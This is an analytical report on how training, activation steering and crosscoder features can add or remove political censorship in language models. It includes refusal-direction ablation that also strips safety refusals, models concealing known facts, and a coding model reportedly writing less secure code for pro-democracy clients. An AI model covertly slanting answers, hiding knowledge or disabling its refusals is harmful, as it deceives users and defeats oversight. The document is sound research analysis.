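All but one of the trained models kept nearly all of their general ability, scoring within one percentage point of the original model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception, which the team had trained on false claims about food safety, scored 16 points lower. It was also the only model whose training answers were plainly untrue, which hints that training a model to falsify facts may reduce its ability more than training it to slant them, though one dataset is weak evidence.

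Graham and colleagues also tried putting five of the training examples in the system prompt without changing the weights. On economics questions, this produced most of the shift that training did. On other subjects, it usually produced much less. A censor with a short list of subjects might even prefer the prompt, because it has nearly the same effect on those subjects and fewer unintended effects on others.

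*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on raw text from Chinese state media, without any question-and-answer pairs, can also make a model's answers more pro-government. According to a page that accompanies the study, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a model trained on 6,400 documents with text scripted by the state gave the more pro-government answer in about 80% of comparisons with the original model on questions in Chinese about China, where chance would give 50%. The method needs many more documents than fine-tuning needs examples, but a state already has the documents.

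For several of these experiments, Chen and colleagues and Graham and colleagues sent their examples to OpenAI, which fine-tunes its models for paying customers, instead of running the training themselves. A government would need OpenAI's consent to run a national chatbot this way, but the experiments show that someone who has the examples can pay a company to supply the model and train it.

### Plain fine-tuning, DPO and ORPO

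All the fine-tuning above was supervised. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reviews similar work on models from Mistral, OpenAI and Meta. Some of that work retrained all the weights and some only a small part, and the paper concludes that either approach can embed an ideology. If supervised fine-tuning, the oldest and simplest method, is enough, later papers on preference training may have helped censors little.

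Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, compared the methods directly, though their aim was to suppress propaganda rather than produce it. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 and about 1,000 pairs of articles. Each pair covered the same claim, with one article written as propaganda and the other, the preferred one, written neutrally. They trained three versions on a single A100 chip, one with supervised fine-tuning on the neutral articles alone, one with DPO, and one with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), a newer method that combines fine-tuning and preference training in one step.

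The team then asked each version to write propaganda on 250 new claims and used a classifier to judge the results. Three people had checked a sample of the classifier's earlier labels and mostly agreed with them.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles judged to be propaganda | Propaganda techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
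| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The techniques included name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear. ORPO did best on both measures, with a substantial advantage in the number of techniques. But in the share of propaganda, it beat plain fine-tuning by only 10 articles out of 250, which could easily be chance. DPO did worse than plain fine-tuning on this measure, even though it also trained on the rejected articles.

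The methods might rank differently in other experiments, because Jose and colleagues used similar settings for all three. DPO might have done better with settings chosen for it, or after supervised fine-tuning, which is how developers often use it. All three methods removed most of the propaganda, which suggests that training at all mattered more than using the most recent method.

A system prompt did not work as a substitute. When the researchers used one to tell GPT-4o to be factual and produce no propaganda, then asked for propaganda as a user would, the classifier still flagged 99% of its articles. A censor who relies on a system prompt would have the same trouble with users who ask for what it forbids, at least on a model as compliant as GPT-4o.

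### Swapping the preferences

Jose and colleagues did not test training with the propaganda preferred and the neutral article rejected. The DPO loss works the same way in either direction, but the model may not respond equally to both, because earlier training has already shaped its behavior. The original Llama already wrote propaganda in 77% of cases when asked, so reversed training could not add much there. A propagandist would care more about whether the model inserted propaganda into answers to ordinary questions, which the experiment didn't measure.

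The swapped dataset would also be of limited use to a particular government. It would teach a model to use more appeals to fear and flag-waving when writing about whatever claim the user supplies, but it wouldn't teach the model which claims the government wants people to believe. Jose and colleagues offer the dataset on request rather than posting it online.

Experiments with political slant give better evidence because they include training toward both the left and the right. In Graham and colleagues' main test, training on right-wing and left-wing economics answers produced average shifts of almost the same size, 0.19 and 0.17 on their scale. But when they repeated the training on Gemma-3, an open model from Google, the leftward shift was about twice the rightward one. When they mixed the political examples with an equal number of ordinary ones, the left-wing training still had a clear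 effect on all ten other political subjects tested, while the right-wing training had a clear effect on only two.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite imbalance, with larger shifts to the right. Much of this is due to where the models started on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that started at −0.6 could move 1.6 points to the right but only 0.4 to the left. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) used prompts instead of training to give models political personas. Right-wing authoritarian personas moved every model as intended, while left-libertarian ones had mixed effects on the economic views of the smaller models.

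Reversing the preferences therefore works, but a censor could not assume that a published safety result would carry over at the same strength. Left and right in American politics also correspond poorly to loyalty and dissent in China, and none of these experiments trained one model to defend a government and an otherwise identical one to criticise it.

### With and without the published methods

Testing the objection to publishing alignment research would require a different kind of experiment. Two similar teams would get the same model, computers and orders about what to censor, but only one could use published alignment methods. The researchers would measure how long each team took to pass tests like China's, and how well its chatbot censored afterwards. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment.

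An experiment comparing two teams that build censorship into a model, one with the alignment literature and one without, would be hard to run well. Engineers can't forget the papers they have read, and the AI systems that help them write code have been trained on those papers. The choice of starting model could also decide the result. If both teams began with a finished chatbot such as Qwen, each would probably need only a few dozen examples per topic and some simple fine-tuning, so the published methods would make little difference. If they began with a model fresh from pre-training, the team without the literature would first have to work out how to turn it into a chatbot.

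The closest substitute is the comparison in *When Agents Persuade*, if plain fine-tuning represents what a team would do without research on preference training. In that case, the research would have improved the result by four percentage points for a team that chose ORPO and worsened it for one that chose DPO. The result might be different for political censorship, because China's tests also penalise wrongful refusals. Training on pairs of answers could help a model distinguish questions it should refuse from similar ones it should answer, but none of these studies measured that.

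## Experiments that take political censorship out of a model

Researchers have also taken models that already censor and tried to make them answer. This can work only if the model has learned the facts, and many Chinese models evidently have. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, put 32 English questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to Zhipu's GLM-Z1, which answered all of them accurately and in detail. When he asked in Chinese, it refused some questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

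Someone who has the model's weights can extract this knowledge by altering the model's internal activity while it runs, or by training it further. AI safety researchers did much of the research behind both methods. People often reply to the objection by saying that open publication helps the censored at least as much as the censor, and these experiments are therefore the best test of that claim.

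### The refusal direction

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If two kinds of prompt produce consistently different activations, the difference is a direction in that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction linked to refusal. They averaged a model's activations $h$ over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

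$$r = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(h) - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(h)$$

They then removed from the activations whatever lay along this direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, and $h \cdot \hat{r}$ measures how far the activations extend along $\hat{r}$. In two dimensions, with $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 10)$, that distance is $3 + 8 = 11$. Subtracting $11\hat{r}$ from $h$ leaves $(-1.6, 1.2)$, which has no component along $\hat{r}$.

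The chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the direction, the models refused far fewer and produced unsafe text. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, so the first well-known paper on the subject already showed that the method can either reduce or increase refusals.

A direction found this way comes from requests for help with crimes and weapons, so removing it also removes safety refusals. Someone who only wants a model to discuss Tiananmen would prefer a separate direction for politics. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect one, because it compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they have distinct directions. However, pushing a model along any of these directions has much the same overall effect on how readily it refuses.

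Frank, chief scientist at MACE AI, measured the angle between the political direction and the safety direction in five models. In four, the two were almost at right angles, which suggests that an engineer could remove political refusals without affecting safety refusals. But two of these four, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and the Chinese model Yi-1.5-9B, had little or no political censorship to remove. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, the two directions nearly coincided in the early layers when he used one set of political questions, but not when he used a broader set.

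He then removed the political direction from four models and reports that three of them gave accurate answers. But the improvement was small. Across those three, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive answers fell from six to four. The three had refused about a tenth of his questions or fewer before the change, and one of them was Microsoft's.

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B censored much more, and removing the direction damaged the model. It stopped refusing but described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign. Across 96 answers, it named the wrong event in 39% and the wrong date in another 20%, and only 1% were accurate. Frank thinks that in this model the direction encodes both knowledge of the event and the fact that it is sensitive. *Refusal Steering* (2025), which also disables political refusals in Chinese models,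 reports more truthful and nuanced answers, so a more careful version of the method may avoid such damage.

The work also has to be repeated for each model. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B, refusals went from five out of 48 to four. Within Qwen3-8B, a direction taken from Tiananmen questions removed nearly all refusals on that subject, but one taken from eight subjects together reduced refusals only from about 24% to 18%.

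### Turning refusals up and down

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, developed a more adjustable version of the technique. They scored each prompt by how likely the model was to refuse it, and used the scores as weights when averaging the activations. While the model ran, they added a multiple of the resulting vector, from −1 (less refusal) to +1 (more). They tested eight models, including these five, and had another model estimate the probability that each answer was a refusal:

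| Model | Harmful requests: before → after steering at −1 | Ordinary requests: before → after steering at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B (Google) | 94% → 2% | 2% → 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 92% → 11% | 1% → 93% |
| Qwen-7B (Alibaba) | 94% → 16% | 2% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 91% → 6% | 1% → 100% |
| Yi-1.5-6B (01.AI) | 66% → 7% | 1% → 69% |

In most of these models, the vector could cause refusals about as well as it removed them. But a chatbot that refuses everything is no use to a censor, who would have to switch the vector on only for political questions. The censor would need a classifier to recognise those questions, and with a good classifier could block them without the vector.

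The two University of Virginia researchers also studied three versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They used 1,455 prompts about Chinese politics that others had collected because Chinese models were likely to censor them. The largest version skipped its written reasoning on 75% of these prompts, compared with 3% of harmful prompts, such as requests for help with crimes, and 2% of harmless ones. It refused 44% of the political prompts and 26% of the harmful ones.

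These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Naseh and colleagues, who found almost no censorship in DeepSeek's distilled models. The two teams used different prompts and may have run the models differently, which could explain some of the gap. Because of this gap, neither figure is reliable on its own.

Cyberey and Evans called the skipped reasoning "thought suppression" and found a vector for that too. Steering the 7-billion-parameter version in the negative direction along this vector made it reason again, and in the examples they give, it then answered questions it had refused. When asked why Tiananmen is a taboo subject, it listed government censorship among the reasons.

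The Taiwan example is less reassuring. Without steering, the model's answer repeated the official position that Taiwan is part of China. Moderate steering produced an answer that called the matter complicated, and strong steering produced one that described Taiwan as an independent nation. The last answer is also a political position, one that many governments avoid taking. Someone has to choose how strongly to steer, and the model's internals do not show which strength is neutral.

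### Censorship without refusal

Removing refusals does not fix answers that evade a request without refusing it. In Chinese, models often redirect the user to official channels or qualify an answer so heavily that it is of little help. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) counts 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese as evasions of this kind, compared with 2% in English.

Frank followed the change across several Qwen models by asking each one 16 pointed questions in Chinese. He had Google's Gemini rate the slant of the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda):

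| Model | Release | Refused | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on comparable questions about Western history, such as the Kent State shootings. The sample is small, and human raters agreed with AI judges only a little over half the time on a similar but more detailed task, so the differences between 4.33 and 5.00 may mean little. But the two newest models refused no questions and still gave the official line, so a tool that only removes refusals would have had almost nothing to remove.

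Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found something closer to a control for the slant itself. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, they wanted to discover how a new model differs from an older one without knowing what to look for. They recorded the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the same text, then trained a program called a crosscoder to describe both sets of activations with one long list of features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They reserved 5% of the list for features that only one of the models could use.

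The researchers labelled one of the features reserved for Qwen "CCP alignment". Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen, but it produced propaganda when they turned the feature up and a more truthful answer when they turned it down. They repeated this with 30 prompts, setting the feature to various strengths, and had Anthropic's Claude rate the answers. Agreement with Communist Party positions rose and fell with the feature, and the answers remained coherent. Applying the feature to Llama had almost no effect.

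They also found narrower features in Qwen for the official positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Llama feature made that model assert American superiority. The main Chinese feature appeared every time they trained the crosscoder, but the narrower ones did not always appear. They found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

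The search was also less blind than the method suggests, because Jiralerspong and Bricken already suspected from earlier research that they would find political features. Most features that belonged to only one model corresponded to no important difference in behaviour. They do not claim to know whether the party-line feature came from deliberate training or from the text in Qwen's training data.

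In Qwen3-8B, turning this feature down apparently worked better than removing Frank's political direction. But Claude rated the answers for political alignment and coherence, and an answer that confuses Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor could score well on both. Someone would need to check the facts in the answers before concluding that one method is better.

### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, did check the facts. They mainly wanted to study the AI safety problem of how to get the truth from a model that has learned it but outputs something else. Researchers usually study this with models they have trained to lie, but these may be unrealistically easy to catch, so the team used Chinese models as a natural example.

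The team had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive subjects and put all 960 to Qwen3-32B, five times each. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to adjust their techniques and the other 90 to test them. To establish the facts, they asked GPT-4.1 mini each question 20 times, split its answers into single statements, and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model. This gave them more than 1,500 facts. For a question about how people in China remember Tiananmen, the facts included candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the image of the man in front of the tanks.

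They then tried several kinds of technique on Qwen3-32B and on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

- changing only the text that the model receives, which included some of the most effective techniques;
- removing the refusal direction from the weights, followed by light training to repair any damage;
- pushing the activations towards honesty while the model runs;
- training the model on examples of honesty that have nothing to do with China.

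The last of these used conversations in which the assistant stayed honest although its instructions encouraged deception, or admitted to deceiving the user earlier. Over ten answers to each question, the original smaller model got 26% of the facts right more often than it contradicted them. After the honesty training, that share rose to 73%.

None of the training examples mentioned the sensitive subjects, so the model must already have known these facts. The examples also generally worked better when the censored models themselves had written the answers, so the model can't have learned the facts from a Western one. Even ordinary chat data with no particular emphasis on honesty made Qwen more truthful. But when DeepSeek had written the answers to the same questions, the training made it less honest.

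The rise from 26% to 73%, the study's most favourable result, comes from one model and pools ten answers per question, whereas a normal user reads one answer and cannot tell which of its statements to believe. Almost all the techniques improved on the original models, but none removed every falsehood. The set of facts also depends on what an American model mentioned.

The choice of questions affects which technique looks best. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes falsely. They say that removing the refusal direction would easily have performed best if they had chosen questions that the model always refused. That older method may therefore still be more useful for models that mostly refuse, such as DeepSeek's recent ones.

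Their most surprising finding was that a censored model could detect lies in its own answers nearly as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini could. They showed the model one of its answers, as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. A reader who suspects an answer could therefore get a fairly good second opinion from the same model. A censor could presumably use the same check to find answers that were too truthful.

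### Modified models that anyone can download

Most people will never steer a model's activations, but they may use a model that someone else has modified. The best-known example is *R1 1776*, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American search company Perplexity retrained and released with open weights in 2025, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity had a commercial reason to do this. eWeek quotes the company as writing that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship".

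Perplexity tested the result on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. People and language models judged whether the answers were evasive. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company claimed to have eliminated the censorship.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 with a different method. A fixed list of questions can only reveal censorship that its writers thought to ask about, so they wrote a program that gets a model to name subjects it avoids, checks whether it refuses them, and uses each confirmed subject to find more. They first tested the program on Tulu 3, an open model whose safety training data are public. It found over 80% of the 36 topics that Tulu 3's developers had trained the model to refuse.

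At full precision, R1 1776 refused none of the political topics. The researchers also ran a version compressed by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory and computing power. Users normally expect quantization to change little, but the compressed model refused ten groups of these topics, including human rights, Taiwan and the Chinese political system. When asked about Tiananmen, it skipped its reasoning and replied that it could not answer, as the original R1 does.

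Perplexity had the same problem. One of its engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had evaluated the full version but served customers a compressed one, which censored much more. This suggests that the retraining had hidden the censorship without fully erasing it, since the small rounding errors from compression were enough to bring it back. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

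More recent releases are harder to judge. On 31 October 2026, the company Interpretic AI published a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. It tested the original and modified models by asking them Pan and Xu's 145 questions in Chinese, according to the news report *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Another language model judged that 98 of the original model's answers to the 113 sensitive questions were censored (86.7%), compared with four of the modified version's (3.5%).

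Interpretic did not name the model that judged the answers or say whether people had checked any of them. It described its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and published no paper or code. As of 1 November, the reporters had found no independent replication. The company warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong, and Frank's results with Qwen3-8B show that an answer can be badly wrong after such an edit.

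The figure for the original model also needs caution. It is almost four times the 22% that Nous Research reported for the same model, though Nous Research used different questions and judged the answers differently. A high score for the original makes Interpretic's improvement look larger.

Tests that only ask political questions may miss other political behaviour. The same news report describes work by Hirundo, a company that repairs open models for other organisations. Hirundo repeatedly asked one of Alibaba's programming models to write the same web service, changing only the client. When the client was a pro-democracy group in Hong Kong, nearly half of the programs let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. Hirundo cannot say whether anyone intended this. After Hirundo trained the model to drop its political bias, the difference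 was no longer statistically significant, but this too is the company's measurement of its own product.

### Who can use an uncensored model

Nearly all of these experiments require a copy of the weights. Most people in China use chatbots through apps and websites, where the company runs the model and users cannot change it. Even if a provider installed an uncensored model, the filters around it could still block the answers, and the law would not allow such a service. However, the Interim Measures do not apply to research or internal use that offers no service to the public, and the reporters who covered Interpretic found no provision in the measures specifically about publishing weights.

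A determined person in China could run a modified model privately, but it would not be easy. The authorities have reportedly blocked Hugging Face, where companies usually post these models. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than a typical home graphics card can hold. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter brings it down to a manageable 14 gigabytes or so. But compression brought the censorship back in R1 1776, so people with modest computers may be most likely to get a model that still censors. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens with the newer releases.

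The benefit also depends on what else these people could use. Someone who can get past the firewall to download an uncensored Qwen can usually reach a Western chatbot too, so they have less reason to want the modified model. Its main advantage is that it works offline, so people can pass it on by hand and their questions leave no record on a company's servers. This could matter a great deal to a few dissidents and journalists, but it would not change what most Chinese users read.

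So far, removing the censorship has probably mostly benefited companies and users outside China, who get a cheap and capable model without the propaganda. But censorship would normally make a Chinese model less attractive abroad, so if foreign companies can remove it, the developer can obey the law at home without losing as many foreign customers.

Foreign users still benefit in an important way from being able to find out what a model conceals. Chinese speakers outside China use these models too, and a company choosing a model needs to know how it will answer them. Interpretability research arguably contributes most by finding hidden censorship. Plain fine-tuning often works well for removing it, as Perplexity and the honesty experiment showed, and was available long before these papers.

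### What a censor gains from the same papers

Cyberey and Evans acknowledge that their method can strengthen or weaken censorship, and that either use could be good or bad. For example, they suggest that a company might steer a chatbot towards refusal for children and away from it for business customers. They still think it is important to publish such knowledge, because otherwise only companies and governments would have it.

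A censor seems to gain little from reversing these vectors to strengthen censorship. The party-line feature in Qwen can make its answers more loyal, but it exists only because Qwen had already learned those positions. A government that wanted to censor Llama could not use it and would have to teach the model what to say, perhaps by fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples per subject, which Naseh and colleagues found sufficient for Taiwan. Steering would mainly help a censor who wanted to adjust the strength of existing censorship quickly, for example around an anniversary.

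Developers can also learn from these published experiments which weaknesses to repair. Rager and colleagues recognise that developers could train their models to resist the new auditing method. They published it because they thought public awareness mattered more and because the tricks it relies on were already known.

A developer who wanted to prevent removal could replace refusals with slanted answers, which removing the refusal direction does not affect. It could also look for a way to tie political censorship to useful knowledge, so that removing one damages the other, as apparently happened by accident in Qwen3-8B. Or it could filter the forbidden facts out of the pre-training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, and then honesty training would not recover them. Research on making safeguards survive retraining would help a censor as much as a safety team. This is a more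 serious form of the objection than the reversed vector, because a censor currently has no easy and reliable way to protect a released model.

There is little sign that Chinese developers have tried any of this for that purpose. Qwen has moved towards slanted answers, but Alibaba may only have wanted its chatbot to sound more helpful. Casademunt and colleagues also tested three much larger models, from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba, using techniques that don't require access to the weights. All three gave far more honest answers. Other researchers had published similar techniques about two years earlier. Chinese regulators test the service that the public uses, so companies may see no reason to spend money protecting the copies that foreigners download.

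People who remove censorship from open models have an advantage in timing. The operator of a firewall can update it when a new circumvention tool appears, but Alibaba cannot change the copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. It can only make the next model's censorship harder to remove, or withhold that model's weights.

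## What papers, datasets and code reveal about who learns from whom

The objection to publishing alignment research is most persuasive if democracies invent the methods and authoritarian states copy them. Developers' papers cite earlier work, and their reports on new models often name the algorithms, datasets and software they used, so there is a fairly good record of who borrowed from whom. It shows methods moving in both directions between the United States and China, although most of the early methods were American.

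### Methods and data that crossed the Pacific

Chinese companies hurried to catch up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Stanford HAI's policy analysis *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories at first built on Meta's Llama, but the best Chinese models did not depend on American ones for long. Researchers in each country now use the other's models. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) cites WIRED's count of more than 5,000 papers from the NeurIPS conference. Llama was a key element in over 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen models played a part in over 60 by American authors. About 3% of the papers were collaborations between Chinese and American institutions.

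That count covers all AI research, but two developers have described in detail how they borrowed alignment methods. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how the state-owned company China Telecom trained its chatbots. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, published similar accounts of its open models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025).

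The table also includes two Chinese releases with their own papers. *BeaverTails* (2023) introduced a safety dataset from Peking University, and *HybridFlow* (2024) introduced verl, a training library from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

| Item | Published | Origin | Link with the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2017 | OpenAI | DeepSeek modified it to make GRPO |
| TRL (library) | 2020 | Hugging Face | includes GRPO |
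| RLHF paper and preference data | 2022 | Anthropic | ByteDance's paper on verl cites the RLHF paper |
| DPO | 2023 | Stanford | China Telecom used it for TeleChat |
| BeaverTails (preference data) | 2023 | Peking University | Chinese researchers combined it with a variant of DPO |
| GRPO | 2024 | DeepSeek | Ai2 used it for OLMo 2 |
| LLaMA-Factory (library) | 2024 | Beihang University, Beijing | includes DPO |
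| OpenRLHF (library) | 2024 | mainly Chinese developers | includes PPO |
| verl (library) | 2024 | ByteDance | includes PPO |
| Qwen3 (open weights) | 2025 | Alibaba | Ai2 used its answers to train Olmo 3 |

The evidence of use abroad is strongest for DPO, GRPO and Qwen3, because foreign developers reported using them. For BeaverTails and the three Chinese libraries, the links show only that Chinese researchers built on American methods. Download counts or software citations would better measure how many people outside China use that dataset and those libraries.

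BeaverTails shows how closely the two countries' work can combine. It contains prompts meant to provoke a model, with separate human judgements of which answer is more helpful and which is less harmful. Its makers also released two models trained on these judgements, one to score helpfulness and one to score harm. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used both models and 10,000 items of the data to test a version of DPO that balances several goals. So a Chinese developer that wants this kind of safety data does not need Anthropic's.

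### What China Telecom used

China Telecom's report lists its methods unusually fully. The company trained its TeleChat2.5 and T1 models on written answers, then on preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning:

| Method or tool | Where it came from | What China Telecom used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, citing a 2022 paper | OpenAI | conversation, safety, mathematics, code and other skills |
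| DPO | Stanford | general quality of answers |
| An extra term in the DPO loss | Meta and New York University | better performance |
| Ignoring the tokens that end an answer | Meta's Llama 3 report | more stable DPO training |
| A language model as judge | a group led from Berkeley | scoring open-ended answers |
| REINFORCE++, run with OpenRLHF | mainly Chinese developers | mathematics, code and the use of software tools |
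| Dynamic sampling | ByteDance | more stable reinforcement learning |

Dynamic sampling discards prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because all the answers to such a prompt earn the same reward and comparing them teaches the model nothing. It comes from DAPO, a training system that *APPO* (2026) attributes to ByteDance and describes as a remedy for instability in GRPO. So DeepSeek simplified an American algorithm, ByteDance improved DeepSeek's version, and China Telecom used one of the improvements with another algorithm.

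Wang and colleagues made 98,273 preference pairs for DPO, using answers from TeleChat itself and from several other models, both open and proprietary. A judge model scored open-ended answers from 0 to 10 for usefulness, adherence to instructions, integrity and accuracy. The preferred answer needed at least 8 points, and the rejected answer, always one of TeleChat's own, had to score at least 2 points lower. They repeated the process for three rounds, each time making new pairs with the latest model.

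American research clearly saved China Telecom work at this stage, because the company used Stanford's algorithm with refinements from Meta and had to invent little itself. It could have added agreement with official positions as a fifth criterion for the judge without changing the rest of the procedure.

But the report does not say that it did. The step closest to censorship is a content filter. When the engineers prepared the written answers for fine-tuning, they checked them against a database of sensitive keywords, and people reviewed whatever was flagged. The report describes the purpose as safety and does not say whether the keywords were political, although Chinese rules make that likely. It cites no research for this step. The company may also have done political training that it left out of a public report, so we can't tell from the listed methods what made TeleChat acceptable to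 the regulator.

### What DeepSeek used, and what it gave up

DeepSeek relied more on its own methods for R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, traces the project through the first version of the company's report, from January 2025. The engineers first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3. They used simple rules to reward correct answers and reasoning in the required format. They did not use a reward model at this stage because R1-Zero might have exploited the reward model's flaws.

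DeepSeek's engineers also tried two ideas that Western laboratories had made prominent. The first, the subject of an influential OpenAI paper in 2023, was to reward each step of a solution separately. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The second was to search through many possible continuations, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did in the game of Go, but they could not train a good enough model to estimate how promising each continuation was. DeepSeek gave up both ideas and published the reasons, which should save other developers, including American ones, some wasted effort.

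For the finished R1, DeepSeek used three main alignment methods:

- supervised fine-tuning, a standard method that OpenAI and others had already used for chatbots, to teach the model to write readable answers;
- GRPO, its own modification of OpenAI's PPO, for the reinforcement learning;
- reward models trained on preferences and safety labels, which follow the RLHF work of OpenAI and Anthropic, for helpfulness and harmlessness.

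The third method is the most useful for political censorship. DeepSeek developed GRPO for mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO raised a small model's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 82.9% to 88.2%. A program can also check whether an answer matches a stock refusal. But it can't use a simple rule to check whether a long answer about Taiwan follows the official line closely enough, so a developer using GRPO to train slanted answers needs people, a reward model or another chatbot to judge them.

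DeepSeek may have obtained some of that judgement from Anthropic's Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of conducting more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek reportedly used some of them to generate censorship-safe answers to political questions, including questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. In others, Claude graded answers against a set of criteria and so served as a reward model.

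Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. It provides no records that outsiders could check and does not say how many of the exchanges were political. If the accusation is true, though, DeepSeek got this help even though Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and would have got it even if Anthropic had published no research.

### An American model built with Chinese methods

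Ai2's models show the opposite flow. The institute trained OLMo 2 with supervised fine-tuning, then Stanford's DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, it switched to DeepSeek's GRPO in the last stage and no longer needed a reward model there. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GRPO compared them with one another.

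For Olmo 3, Ai2 also used Alibaba's models to make preference pairs, taking the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about one-fiftieth of the size. Fine-tuning Olmo on only the preferred answers made it worse on every test, probably because it had already learned from better answers. Training on the pairs with DPO produced strong gains in mathematics and code. The DPO-trained version was still better than the version without DPO after both had a further 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

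In the propaganda experiment by Jose and colleagues, preference training with DPO did worse than plain fine-tuning on one of two measures. With Olmo 3, however, DPO succeeded where fine-tuning on the same answers failed. A censor with only mediocre official answers might similarly get more out of them by pairing each with a worse one, but Ai2 tested reasoning, and nobody knows whether the effect carries over to politics.

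Ai2 could have trained Olmo 3 without Qwen3, since there are other pairs of strong and weak models. It could also have kept using PPO for OLMo 2. Similarly, a Chinese developer that uses an American method may not have needed it. A model report shows that the method was available and that the developer chose it, but not whether it saved an afternoon of work or a year.

### Counting papers by country

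Case studies cannot show how much each country contributes overall. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has published several counts of AI safety articles. *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023, and *AI safety* covers 2019 to 2024. Top-cited articles are the 10% with the most citations in each year.

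| Period | All articles: US | All articles: China | Top-cited: US | Top-cited: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The apparent halving of the American share in two years is probably an artefact. In the middle edition, 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had an American author. The latest edition has only 11,829 such articles, although it covers a later and busier period. ETO has probably changed how it identifies safety articles or their authors' countries, so the three editions don't reliably show a trend.

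Comparisons within one edition are safer. In the latest edition, China's yearly output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, while America's grew by 66%. American articles still averaged more citations, 48 to China's 36. Tsinghua University in Beijing had the most top-cited safety articles of any institution, with 145, ahead of Carnegie Mellon's 126.

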